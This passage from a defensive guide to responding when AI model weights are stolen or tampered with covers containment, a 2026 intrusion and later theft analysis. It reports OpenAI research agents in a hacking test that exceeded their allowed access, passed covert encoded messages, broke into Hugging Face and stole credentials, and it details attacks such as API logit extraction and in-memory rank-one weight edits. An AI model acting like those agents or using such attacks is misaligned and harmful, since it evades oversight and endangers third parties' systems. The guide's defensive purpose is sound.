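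For a suspected theft, the first two measures matter most. Withdrawing the model helps only if the thief is using the inference servers. For suspected tampering, the officer should freeze deployment at once and withdraw the model unless the change is clearly harmless. If the suspicious change affects only the connected tools, switching them off may be enough, and the model can go on answering questions. CoSAI lists disabling tools and resetting stored memory among the measures for particular kinds of system.

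Revoking credentials one at a time is a common mistake, because an intruder who loses one account can use another to create a new one. The team should list every credential that the compromised machines could read, and revoke them together as far as it can. It should also check for accounts created since the intrusion began. If the list will take hours to complete, cutting network access first gives the team time to finish it.

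### A vulnerability with no sign of use

Sometimes an organisation learns that a flaw exists but has no sign that anybody has exploited it. It should block outside access to the affected system straight away, even if the patch isn't ready. It should also take a snapshot before patching, because installing a new version restarts the software and may overwrite traces of an earlier attack.

The next job is to search the logs back to the day the flaw was introduced or the day the organisation first ran the affected system, whichever came later. Starting from the day the flaw became public isn't enough, because someone may have found it earlier and kept quiet.

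Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a chain of flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, free software that loads AI models and answers requests to them. The flaws could let an outsider without an account take full control of a Triton server, then steal its models, read the data that customers sent, alter the answers and try to move further into the network. Wiz reported the flaws to NVIDIA on 15 May 2025. On 4 August, NVIDIA announced that version 25.07 fixed them, and Wiz published its findings the same day. Triton's users therefore learned of the danger 81 days after Wiz had told NVIDIA, a delay that is normal for coordinated disclosure. Press reports at the time mentioned no known attacks that used the flaws.

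Suppose an organisation put the example model on an affected Triton server on 1 February 2025 and installed the fix on 6 August. The server was vulnerable for 186 days. If the network team keeps traffic records for 30 days, the records available on 6 August go back only to 7 July, so the organisation has no traffic records for the first 156 days. Logs of checkpoint reads won't show whether the weights were stolen in that period, because the server was authorised to load them. Even an outbound limit of 1 Mbit/s wouldn't rule out theft, since an attacker could have copied out the whole model in 93 days.

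Whether the missing records should count as a compromise can reasonably depend on whether the concern is tampering or theft. If the organisation presumes tampering, it rebuilds the server from clean software, checks the weights against their recorded hash and replaces every credential that the server could read. This may take only a day or two, so the organisation should do it whenever outsiders could reach the flaw and the logs can't rule out a compromise of the server.

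Presuming theft is much more burdensome, because no check can make the organisation safe again and it may have to plan for an attacker having a copy. The decision should therefore depend on how likely theft was. If only the organisation's own application servers could reach Triton, an attacker would have needed to break into one of those first. In that case, the organisation can record the gap and move on unless something else looks wrong. If the server was open to the internet, the most dangerous days were probably the two after 4 August, when anybody could study the published findings and the fix. The surviving logs cover both days, and the team should search them first.

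A clean result for those days makes theft much less likely, but it doesn't rule out theft during the earlier 156 days. If a model's theft would endanger the public, an open server and five months without records are enough reason to treat the weights as possibly stolen, but they probably aren't enough for an ordinary commercial model. An organisation can avoid having to make this judgement in a future incident by keeping traffic records for longer.

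### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face is unusually useful to study because defenders at both Hugging Face and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, have published their accounts. The responders had to make most of the decisions described above, although the incident wasn't a theft of model weights. OpenAI's account is *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

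OpenAI had warnings well before the intrusion. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a port sweep, in which a program checks which network services respond. Responders traced it to a test of the models' hacking skills and found that the agents were using an internal software server to pass messages to each other. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. Their decision is understandable, because they knew the source of the activity and a hacking test is supposed to involve hacking. But the activity wasn't harmless, because the agents were attacking a server that wasn't part of the exercise.

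On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator access to it. That same day they took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They put a rebuilt server into service early on 6 July with the known flaws blocked, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the open internet again. OpenAI writes that its leaders responsible for incident response hadn't yet understood the significance of the messages between agents. The containment was quick and orderly, but the company lifted it before finding out what the agents had been trying to do.

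The intrusion at Hugging Face began on Saturday 11 July. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a system that uses language models to sort security alerts and connect related ones. According to the company's later timeline, as reported by noze, several layers of security produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or connected them in time. Both accounts can be true if the system made the connection late. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes the company as saying that the agents were in its systems for roughly two and a half days. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which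 suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

The company closed the two flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the affected credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution. It also checked for tampering because the agents had gained write access to its source code. noze reports that the review found no unauthorised changes to the code, and that the published software packages matched their expected hashes. Records of network traffic ruled out bulk copying from an internal database. An organisation without such hashes and traffic records could not have ruled out either tampering or bulk copying.

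The investigators needed the agents' own logs to work out what had happened. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation that it retrieved some of these logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. Responders who want logs from somebody else's machine should normally ask its operator, since accessing the machine themselves may be illegal.

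Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models through their providers' interfaces. The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands and malicious programs, and the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download), and ran it on its own hardware. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside provider. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days, though it ran no comparison.

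The choice of model also affected containment. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken, because the agents had encoded their traffic. The investigators found the rest after they reproduced the encoding and used GLM-5.2 for much of the decoding. If a team had stopped at the plain search and replaced only the credentials it found, the other three quarters would have remained usable.

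Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. This is good advice, provided the model runs on machines the intruder can't reach and is isolated from other systems. Isolation is needed because the logs contain text the attacker wrote, which may include instructions aimed at the model reading them. CoSAI warns that AI tools used for forensic work can become targets themselves.

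OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, it received an alarm about unusual use of credentials on its own systems. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, at 17:37, and in the meantime the agents read 956 secrets from a password store. In the same time, an attacker could have copied the example model two and a half times over a 1 Gbit/s connection.

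In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and shut down 311 message-passing areas on the software server. They had also preserved files from an outside account that the agents used for storage, then had the files removed from public view. The files included Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI called, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. This connection would have been harder to make if OpenAI had deleted the files without preserving them.

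Containing the models took longer. By 23 July OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work using the family of research models involved and restricted access to their weights. Six days later, on 29 July, it found another checkpoint from the same family still running, with so little traffic that nobody had noticed it. The company moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

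OpenAI has since changed its default. Its monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most serious alarms page them day and night. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June. But in an hour, a thief could copy almost half of the example model at 1 Gbit/s, and all of it at 10 Gbit/s. The rule suits suspicious behaviour that people need to interpret, but outbound transfers of weights still need an automatic limit.

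## When the model has been stolen or copied

Once a thief has a complete copy of the weights, containment can only prevent a second theft. The organisation still has to find out what else the thief took, judge what the thief can do with it, and make the copy less useful where possible. A study of how to protect model weights from theft by the US research organisation RAND (2024) excludes planning for the aftermath, so most of the steps below rest on ordinary security practice and on reasoning about what a thief could do.

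### What else the thief took

Investigators first list the checkpoint files that the intruder took, then everything else that the intruder's accounts could read. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the traces that an AI system leaves, including checkpoints, access logs and backups. It advises investigators to look for traces from every stage of a system's life, whichever stage the crime affected. This is useful after a theft because weights are often stored near training settings, test results and notes on known weaknesses, all of which help a thief. Some evidence may be held outside the organisation. For instance, a company that rents out training hardware may have usage logs that the intruder couldn't delete.

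| What the thief took besides the released weights | What it adds |
|---|---|
| A checkpoint from before safety training | A model that mostly doesn't refuse requests, with no further work |
| The running averages that the training algorithm keeps | The ability to continue the developer's own training run |
| Inference code and a description of the architecture | A working model straight away. Without them the thief loses time, but RAND thinks the structure of the weights might reveal the architecture. |
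| Filters and the system prompt | A private replica of the live service on which to rehearse attacks |
| Passwords and keys in configuration files | A way back in |
| A version fine-tuned on customers' data | Possibly some of that data, if the model memorised it |

The thief may have only part of the model. An hour of copying at 1 Gbit/s yields 45% of the example model, and a language model with half its layers missing doesn't produce sensible text. The organisation should still record exactly which files the thief copied, because a second theft, even of a slightly older checkpoint, might supply the missing layers.

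### What the copy can do without its safeguards

Pre-release tests may understate the danger if the testers ran the model behind its filters and left its trained refusals in place, because a thief can avoid both. The organisation should therefore put the same checkpoint on isolated machines, train away the refusals and repeat the tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks. It should also connect the tools that a thief could obtain and try further training on specialist material. The resulting model is more dangerous than the stolen one, so the team must guard it closely and delete it afterwards.

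The team should compare the stolen model's results with those of the best freely downloadable model, because the theft adds only the difference. That difference may shrink as free models improve, or grow if people build better tools around the stolen one, so the organisation should repeat the comparison every few months.

The cost of running a stolen model is unlikely to stop a thief. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At that price, a billion tokens cost under $5,000, while reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The example model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so a thief would need at least thirteen processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which can be rented.

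What happens after a theft depends heavily on who the thief is. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to describe 38 ways to steal weights and five levels of attacker. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals who want money to well-resourced states. The third level includes skilled hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. For each method, the experts judged how likely a single operation at each level was to succeed against an average technology company with only commonplace defences. They judged eight methods likely to be feasible only for the top two levels. These are opinions, and RAND found that the experts agreed much less about the strongest attackers than about the weakest.

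If investigators find traces of one of those eight methods, they should assume that a state has the weights, and the organisation's own government needs to know. A state will probably keep its copy private, so searching the internet for it is nearly pointless. A criminal is more likely to sell the weights, demand a ransom or post them. Finding only simpler methods doesn't rule out a state, because a state can also use a stolen password, and RAND's higher levels include all the abilities of the lower ones.

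### Revoking the keys to encrypted weights

Encryption can make stolen files useless, provided the thief took them in encrypted form and never got the key. In a common arrangement, a data key encrypts the weights, and a master key inside a separate key service encrypts the data key. To load the model, a server sends the encrypted data key to the key service for decryption. A thief who has copied the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key still needs the service to decrypt that key, and the organisation can prevent this by disabling the master key.

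The responders should first disable the intruder's access to the key service, then search the service's logs for any requests the intruder made. If they find none, they re-encrypt the copies they need under a new key and destroy the old master key. Destroying it before re-encrypting would lock the organisation out of its own backups. With a modern 256-bit key, the intruder would have to try up to about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, so the stolen files are useless in practice.

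This remedy is complete when it applies, but it does not apply to many thefts. Storage systems often decrypt files automatically for any account with permission to read them, so an intruder who takes over an engineer's account receives readable weights. An inference server also holds decrypted weights in memory while it runs. Changing the keys after either kind of theft protects only the organisation's remaining copies.

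### Tracing copies by fingerprint

A hash can identify an exact copy of a model, but even a little further training changes the hash. A fingerprint is a feature of the model that should survive such training. Staeves and colleagues mention one method, making the model memorise an artificial, abnormal piece of data. For example, the developer might train the model to complete a meaningless phrase with a particular string of characters. If an unknown chatbot completes the phrase in the same way, it probably runs on the developer's weights.

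One match could be luck, so a developer needs several secret phrases. Suppose it has planted 20, and an unrelated model would give each expected reply 1% of the time. If the replies are independent, the chance of five or more matches is about one in 700,000. Five matches would therefore be strong evidence even if further training had erased the other fifteen. The developer should test the phrases on many unrelated models beforehand, because the result depends heavily on the 1% figure.

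When the suspected copy's weights are available for download, investigators can compare them directly with the original's. A fine-tuned copy's weights usually stay close to the original's, while those of two models trained separately from different random starting points don't line up. A thief can disguise a copy by rearranging its internal units without changing its answers, but investigators can undo the rearrangement through careful comparison.

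Fingerprinting can show where a copy came from, but it doesn't stop anyone from using that copy. It requires a copy that investigators can query or download, so it can't find one that a thief runs in private. A thief who knows about the secret phrases can filter them out, and using them as evidence in public may disclose them. The method is most useful when several outsiders hold the weights legitimately, because the developer can plant different phrases in each copy and then tell which recipient leaked theirs.

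### Takedowns and three public leaks

If a copy appears on a hosting site, the owner can ask the site to remove it. Large sites usually respond to copyright notices, although it is doubtful whether copyright protects weights, since an automatic process sets the numbers. A takedown makes the model harder for casual users to find, but it doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded, and BitTorrent has no central host that could delete the files. The notice also confirms that the files are genuine. It is still worth sending quickly if the model is dangerous or if the owner wants to show a court that it tried to protect its trade secret.

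Three well-known leaks show how little an owner can recover. NovelAI, a company that sells story-writing and image-generation tools, disclosed in October 2022 that an intruder had taken proprietary software and source code. Its image models soon circulated over BitTorrent, and hobbyists built new models on them. NovelAI kept its service running and later released newer models.

In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to LLaMA, a family of language models. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to hosting sites and kept giving researchers access. In July, it released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

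The third leak involved Mistral, a French developer. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Within days, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that it was a compressed version of one of the company's older models. He said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it and that the copy carried a watermark. Mistral didn't demand that the uploader remove the model, but suggested that they credit the company.

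RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports on LLaMA and Miqu. The count ends in 2024 and covers only leaks that became public. Both models leaked through people who had received the weights legitimately, so limiting the developer's outbound traffic would not have helped. None of the three owners got its model back, and all moved on to newer models.

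### Why theft can justify replacing the model

Replacing the live model doesn't affect the thief's copy, but that copy also puts the service at risk. With white-box access to an exact copy of the live model, the thief can test attacks for weeks on their own machines, leaving no failed attempts in the owner's logs. An attack that works on the copy will then usually work on the live model on the first try, unless a filter stops it.

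*Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) tested whether replacing a leaked image classifier would stop attacks computed on the leaked copy. The attacks were adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that make the classifier put them in a category the attacker has chosen. They succeeded against the leaked model 97.2% of the time on average, and against a newly trained version 86.6% of the time. The researchers had deliberately made the new version different, so the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that retraining alone will be enough.

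Their system, Neo, therefore combines a new version of the model with a filter. To make each version different, the developer adds unrelated, computer-generated pictures to every category of the training data, using a different set each time. Each version still does the classifier's original job but responds differently to unusual inputs. The developer trains each version from scratch and keeps the training data and the added pictures on an offline server, so that a thief can't predict the next version.

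The filter works because the attacker has tuned each picture to the leaked model. It runs every incoming picture through both the new and leaked versions and calculates each version's loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability that version gives to the category the new version chose. A small loss means high confidence. Suppose the new version gives a category a probability of 50% and the leaked one gives it 99.9%. The losses are 0.693 and 0.001, a difference of 0.692. This picture would look suspicious, because ordinary pictures produce similar losses on both versions. In the test with everyday objects, their differences centred on zero and stayed below 0.5. After several leaks, the filter compares the new version with every leaked one and uses the largest difference. The owner uses ordinary pictures to set the threshold, based on how many false alarms it can tolerate.

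Shan and colleagues tested this on four tasks, including face recognition and skin cancer diagnosis. After a single theft, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks when it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary pictures, and at least 98.9% when it wrongly flagged 1%. The new versions lost at most 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. When thieves stole several versions and tuned their attacks to all of them at once, the owner could recover from about seven to eleven thefts, depending on the task and the attack. Earlier methods adapted to the same purpose allowed recovery from fewer than two. The researchers also designed seven attacks to evade Neo, but these reduced the number of recoverable thefts by at most 1.7.

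These results have substantial limits. The researchers counted a model as recovered if attacks succeeded no more than 20% of the time, so an attacker might still succeed in up to one of every five tries. At the 5% setting, a service that handles a million pictures a day would wrongly flag 50,000 of them. The filter also needs every leaked version on the live server, so the next intruder would get them all at once. In one task, seven thefts raised the time per picture from 5 to 35 milliseconds. The researchers expect that someone could design stronger attacks against the system.

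Neo has no direct equivalent for language models. Running the stolen version of the example model beside its replacement would roughly double the computation needed for each request. An attacker may also accept many different harmful answers, while the attackers in these tests needed one particular category. But the basic risk still applies to language models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues computed hostile phrases on Vicuna, an openly available language model, and found that some also worked on ChatGPT and other commercial models whose weights they didn't have. If attacks can transfer between different companies' models, they can probably transfer between two versions of one company's model, and more often when the second is only a light fine-tune of the first.

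### When replacement helps

An organisation can measure this carry-over before it commits to a replacement, because it has the stolen checkpoint too. It finds attacks that work on the old model and tries them unchanged on the candidate. If 60 of 400 still work, the success rate is 15%, with a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Even at that rate, an attacker who can try 20 of them has a 1 − 0.85²⁰ = 96% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. If monitoring blocks the attacker after three attempts, the chance falls to 39%, so a new model needs good monitoring too. The measured rate is a minimum, because a real attacker can adjust the old attacks after seeing how the new model answers.

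Replacing the model is worthwhile if a test like this shows that few attacks carry over to the new one and a single successful attack on the live service could do serious damage, for example because the model can send payments or screens software for malware. It is also worthwhile if the organisation already planned to release a substantially different model soon. Changing the filters is much cheaper and should come first, since the thief can't practise against filters they don't have.

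If the main danger is what the thief does with the copy, such as selling access or writing malicious software, a new model only adds cost and delay. A light fine-tune that lets most of the old attacks through also has little value. The team must first close the route the thief used, or the thief may take the new version too.

### Recovering part of a model through its interface

Attackers can extract part of a model without breaking into any system. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered a precise part of commercial language models by sending ordinary queries. Their method shows why a small feature of an interface can matter.

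A language model's last layer turns an internal list g of h numbers into one score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. It multiplies g by a table of weights W, which has l rows and h columns, so the scores are W × g. The vocabulary is much larger than the internal list. In a tiny model with three tokens and an internal list of two numbers, each set of scores is a point in three-dimensional space, but all these points lie on one plane, because two numbers can vary the scores in only two independent directions.

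The same holds for a large model. An attacker sends n random prompts, with n larger than h, and puts the n lists of scores side by side in a table Q. However large n is, Q contains only h independent directions. Singular value decomposition, a standard procedure, measures the size of each direction, and the sizes drop abruptly after the h-th. When the researchers tried this on Pythia-1.4B, whose internal size of 2,048 was public, they got 2,047.

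The same procedure also recovers the layer itself, up to a change of coordinates. It yields W × G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. The attacker knows how the final weights relate to each other but not exactly how the rest of the model uses them.

Commercial interfaces didn't disclose all the scores. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to a token's score to make it more or less likely. An attacker could use these two features to recover the rest. Adding a large bias B to four chosen tokens pushes them into the top five beside a reference token. If y is the log probability of a chosen token and r that of the reference, then y − B − r is the difference between their original scores. Each query reveals four scores, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one prompt takes 12,500 queries and 1,024 prompts take 12.8 million.

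Queries were cheap, however:

| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the internal size | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | about $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | about $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all the sizes were correct. Carlini and colleagues had obtained its permission before they extracted any weights, and deleted the data afterwards. They didn't recover the layers of the two larger models, and they withheld those models' sizes at OpenAI's request. Before publishing, they also notified every service they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

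The researchers suggest several such changes. A provider can remove the bias feature, replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refuse requests that use the bias and log probabilities together. The last option hurts legitimate users least, but it doesn't stop the attack, because the researchers found a way to carry it out without log probabilities at roughly ten times the cost.

If the example model had an internal size of 16,384 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its final layer would contain 1.6 billion weights, or 0.16% of the model's trillion. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more than that layer and no immediate practical use for it. For a vulnerability like this, an urgent change to the interface is the right response, and retraining would be excessive. The same mathematics may also help an owner identify a stolen copy. If the copy's final layer is unchanged,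 it produces scores in the same h directions as the original, and the owner can test for this if the suspect service discloses enough scores.

### The distillation campaigns alleged in 2026

Distillation without permission copies a model's abilities using only its answers. The copy is inexact, so attacks computed on it work less reliably against the original than attacks computed on stolen weights.

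US companies and officials repeatedly accused Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation in 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was among the first to do so, in February. Just Security, a law and policy journal, traces the dispute to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned federal agencies of the practice in an April memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of using thousands of fraudulent accounts. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that Kratsios said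 in July that Moonshot AI had tried to copy Anthropic's Fable model.

The most detailed accusation is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI dated 8 September. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens in millions of requests from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the claims about each company. For example, the agencies say that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that MiniMax redirected its queries to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

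Blocking one account at a time is ineffective against the alleged methods. The companies are said to buy access through "transfer stations" (unofficial resellers that hide where a request comes from), spread requests over pools of premium accounts, and remove identifying details. If a provider blocks one route, the companies' software automatically switches to another. A provider that finds such a campaign should therefore map the whole group of accounts before it acts, just as responders revoke stolen credentials together.

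Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs of distillation, including accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their usage limit immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. A busy company with automated software can show the same signs. If one heavy account in a thousand belonged to a distillation campaign, and a detector caught 90% of those but also flagged 1% of the innocent ones, only about 8% of the flagged accounts would belong to a campaign.

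NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers give suspected imitators less useful answers, for example with shallower reasoning or changes of style, or route them to a weaker model without telling them. The secrecy is meant to keep an imitator from noticing and switching accounts. But with a detector like the one above, eleven in twelve of the customers who received worse answers would be innocent and wouldn't know why their work had suffered. SecureWorld also points out that honest heavy users may now wonder whether their provider is doing this to them. The measure may also work poorly against its main targets, since the agencies say that the most advanced campaigns test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. A provider should verify the customer's identity first and keep secret changes for confirmed cases.

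Shepard reports that none of the six companies immediately responded to Bloomberg's requests for comment. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry called the allegations baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use. The ministry added that US developers had themselves disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes its threat of "resolute countermeasures" if the United States uses the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

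The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, but the agencies accept this. They object to false accounts, evasion of regional limits and breach of the providers' terms, which the ministry's general defence of distillation doesn't address. The agencies' case also has weaknesses. They say that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction. They also link DeepSeek's campaign to the training of its V3 and R1 models, yet the models it allegedly targeted include GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out months after the first versions of V3 and R1. GPT-5 and Grok 4 can only have contributed to later updates.

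After extraction, unlike after a theft, a provider may have a record of what the imitator took, because every answer passed through the provider's systems. If the provider kept the logs, it can see which subjects the imitator concentrated on. It could also train a small model on the same answers to estimate how much ability they transfer, if its privacy rules allow this.

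## Finding out what was altered

When an organisation suspects tampering, its investigators should normally start with the tests that take the least time and computation. Comparing files takes minutes, while searching for a backdoor with an unknown trigger takes far more computation and may still miss it. An early mismatch shows investigators where to look, and later results are easier to interpret once they know which components haven't changed. They shouldn't stop at the first change they find, because an intruder who changed one component may have changed others.

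### Comparing every component with its signed record

Investigators first compute a hash of each component in service and compare it with the hash in the developer's signed records. They should check the serving stack, including the system prompt, before the weights. Hashing a system prompt takes a fraction of a second, while hashing the example model's weights takes eight minutes. More people can usually edit the prompt than the weights, and they don't need machine learning knowledge to do it. If the prompt has been changed, investigators also can't tell whether an odd answer in any later behavioural test came from the prompt or the model.

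In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, block unreviewed changes and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. If this account is right, a team that checked the model's weights first would have found nothing wrong with them while Grok kept posting. xAI didn't name the person responsible, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account.

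The public record also supports checking the software around a model before its weights. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reviewed sources up to 5 August 2026 and found no public forensic confirmation of a backdoor trained into the weights of a released model. But attackers have tampered with the surrounding software. In July 2025, an attacker used a credential with excessive permissions to put destructive instructions into an official release of Amazon's Q coding assistant, and only a syntax error kept them from running. In May 2026, malware in about 323 software packages added startup commands to coding agents' settings. Backdoors in weights are harder to find, so the record probably undercounts them.

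Matsuoka lists sixteen things to hash and record after an attack on an AI agent. They need different kinds of comparison:

| Components | How to compare them |
|---|---|
| Base model, adapters, tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), chat templates (which mark whose turn it is) | Compare hashes with the signed release |
| Runtime, plugins, skills (packaged instructions and code for a task), hooks (commands that run on a set event) | Compare hashes and version numbers, and look for anything extra |
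| Startup prompts, identity files (text that gives an agent its role), tool schemas (descriptions of what each tool does), policy configuration | Compare hashes, then read the changed lines |
| Memory databases, document search indexes, summaries, stored experiences from earlier tasks | Compare with the last approved snapshot, and check who or what wrote each new entry |

The last group changes during normal use, so its hashes will rarely match. The list omits input and output filters and the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words, so investigators should add them.

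If every file's hash matches the one in the developer's signed record, nobody has altered those files since the signing. A match doesn't rule out data poisoning before the signing, changes to anything missing from the record, or changes to weights that a server has already loaded into memory.

### Changes to weights in memory

In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) demonstrated such a change on a small language model. They work for Stealthium, which sells monitoring for graphics processors. Their malicious software library waited until the server had loaded the model, then edited the weights in the processor's memory. The model then gave a false answer about the Moon landing, although its file on disk hadn't changed.

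The edit used a published technique called rank-one model editing. A layer of the model multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a table of weights W. The edit replaces W with W + uvᵀ, where u and v are lists of numbers, so the layer's output becomes Wx + u(v · x). The attacker chooses v so that v · x is large when the text concerns the chosen subject and close to zero otherwise. The model then changes its answer on that subject and behaves almost normally on everything else.

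To check for this, investigators can copy the weights out of the running processor and compare them with the file. They should do this before restarting the server, because restarting loads the clean file again and destroys the evidence. An ordinary server snapshot may not include the graphics processors' memory. The loading software often splits the weights between processors or changes their number format, so the developer needs to record reference hashes from a clean server with the same configuration. The tool that reads the memory should be independent of the suspect software, which could return the clean values instead.

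A match rules out a change present at the time of reading, but not one that the library makes only at certain times, so investigators also need to compare every installed package with its approved version. Stojaczyk and Tinoco describe two compromises in spring 2026, of the packages LiteLLM and Lightning, in which malicious code ran as soon as Python started or a program imported the package. The attackers stole credentials, but the same access would have let them edit weights.

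### Comparing the weights layer by layer

If the hash of the weights doesn't match, investigators need to find out which weights changed. They subtract each table in an earlier checkpoint from the same table in the suspect checkpoint and measure the size of the difference relative to the earlier table. Reading both copies of the example model at two gigabytes per second takes about 17 minutes, plus the time for the arithmetic.

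The pattern of differences can suggest how somebody made the change. A rank-one edit to a table with 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns may alter all 268 million weights, but singular value decomposition of the difference finds only one large independent direction, apart from rounding noise. Merging an adapter into the model typically produces a few directions in each of many tables. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads smaller changes more widely. These patterns don't show what the change does, and an engineer may have made it for a good reason.

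Identical tables rule out any change since the earlier checkpoint but don't show that the earlier checkpoint was clean. The method is also much weaker if the model went through legitimate training after that checkpoint, because training changes nearly all the weights and a malicious change can go unnoticed among them.

Investigators without an earlier copy of the model can look for statistical anomalies in the suspect weights alone. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested this approach from 2020 onwards. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it is fast and works best on small models for which there is a reference set. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. A clean result is therefore very weak evidence that a model with a trillion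 weights has no backdoor.

### Replaying logged inputs

To find out whether a change affects behaviour, investigators can run logged inputs through the old and new versions of the model. Because a model's wording varies from run to run, they should give each version the same prompt and the original answer, then compare the probabilities the two versions assign to each token of that answer. Running the old version twice shows how much these probabilities vary for harmless technical reasons. During a replay, connected tools should return their recorded results, or the test may send a customer's payment a second time.

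If the suspect system gives a harmful answer and the old one doesn't, the investigators run the old weights with the new serving stack, and the new weights with the old stack. If the harmful answer appears only with the new stack, whichever weights it runs, the stack is the cause. If it appears only when both are new, the two changes cause it together, and examining either alone would have missed the problem.

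A replay that turns up no differences shows only that the two versions behave alike on the sampled prompts, which may not include the trigger. If one logged prompt in a million contains it, a random sample of 100,000 has only a 9.5% chance of including such a prompt (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000). Reaching 95% takes about three million prompts. At 1,000 tokens per prompt, running them through both versions costs less than $30,000, based on RAND's 2024 estimate of the price of running a frontier model. Investigators can improve their chances by starting with the conversations that customers complained about and those from the intruder's accounts.

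Replaying logged prompts won't reveal a trigger that the attacker hasn't used yet. It also won't show a difference if the old version contains the same backdoor.

### Tracing bad behaviour to training data

If the weights match their signed record but the model still misbehaves on a clean serving stack, the cause may be its training data. Investigators then trace one bad answer back to the training examples that led to it.

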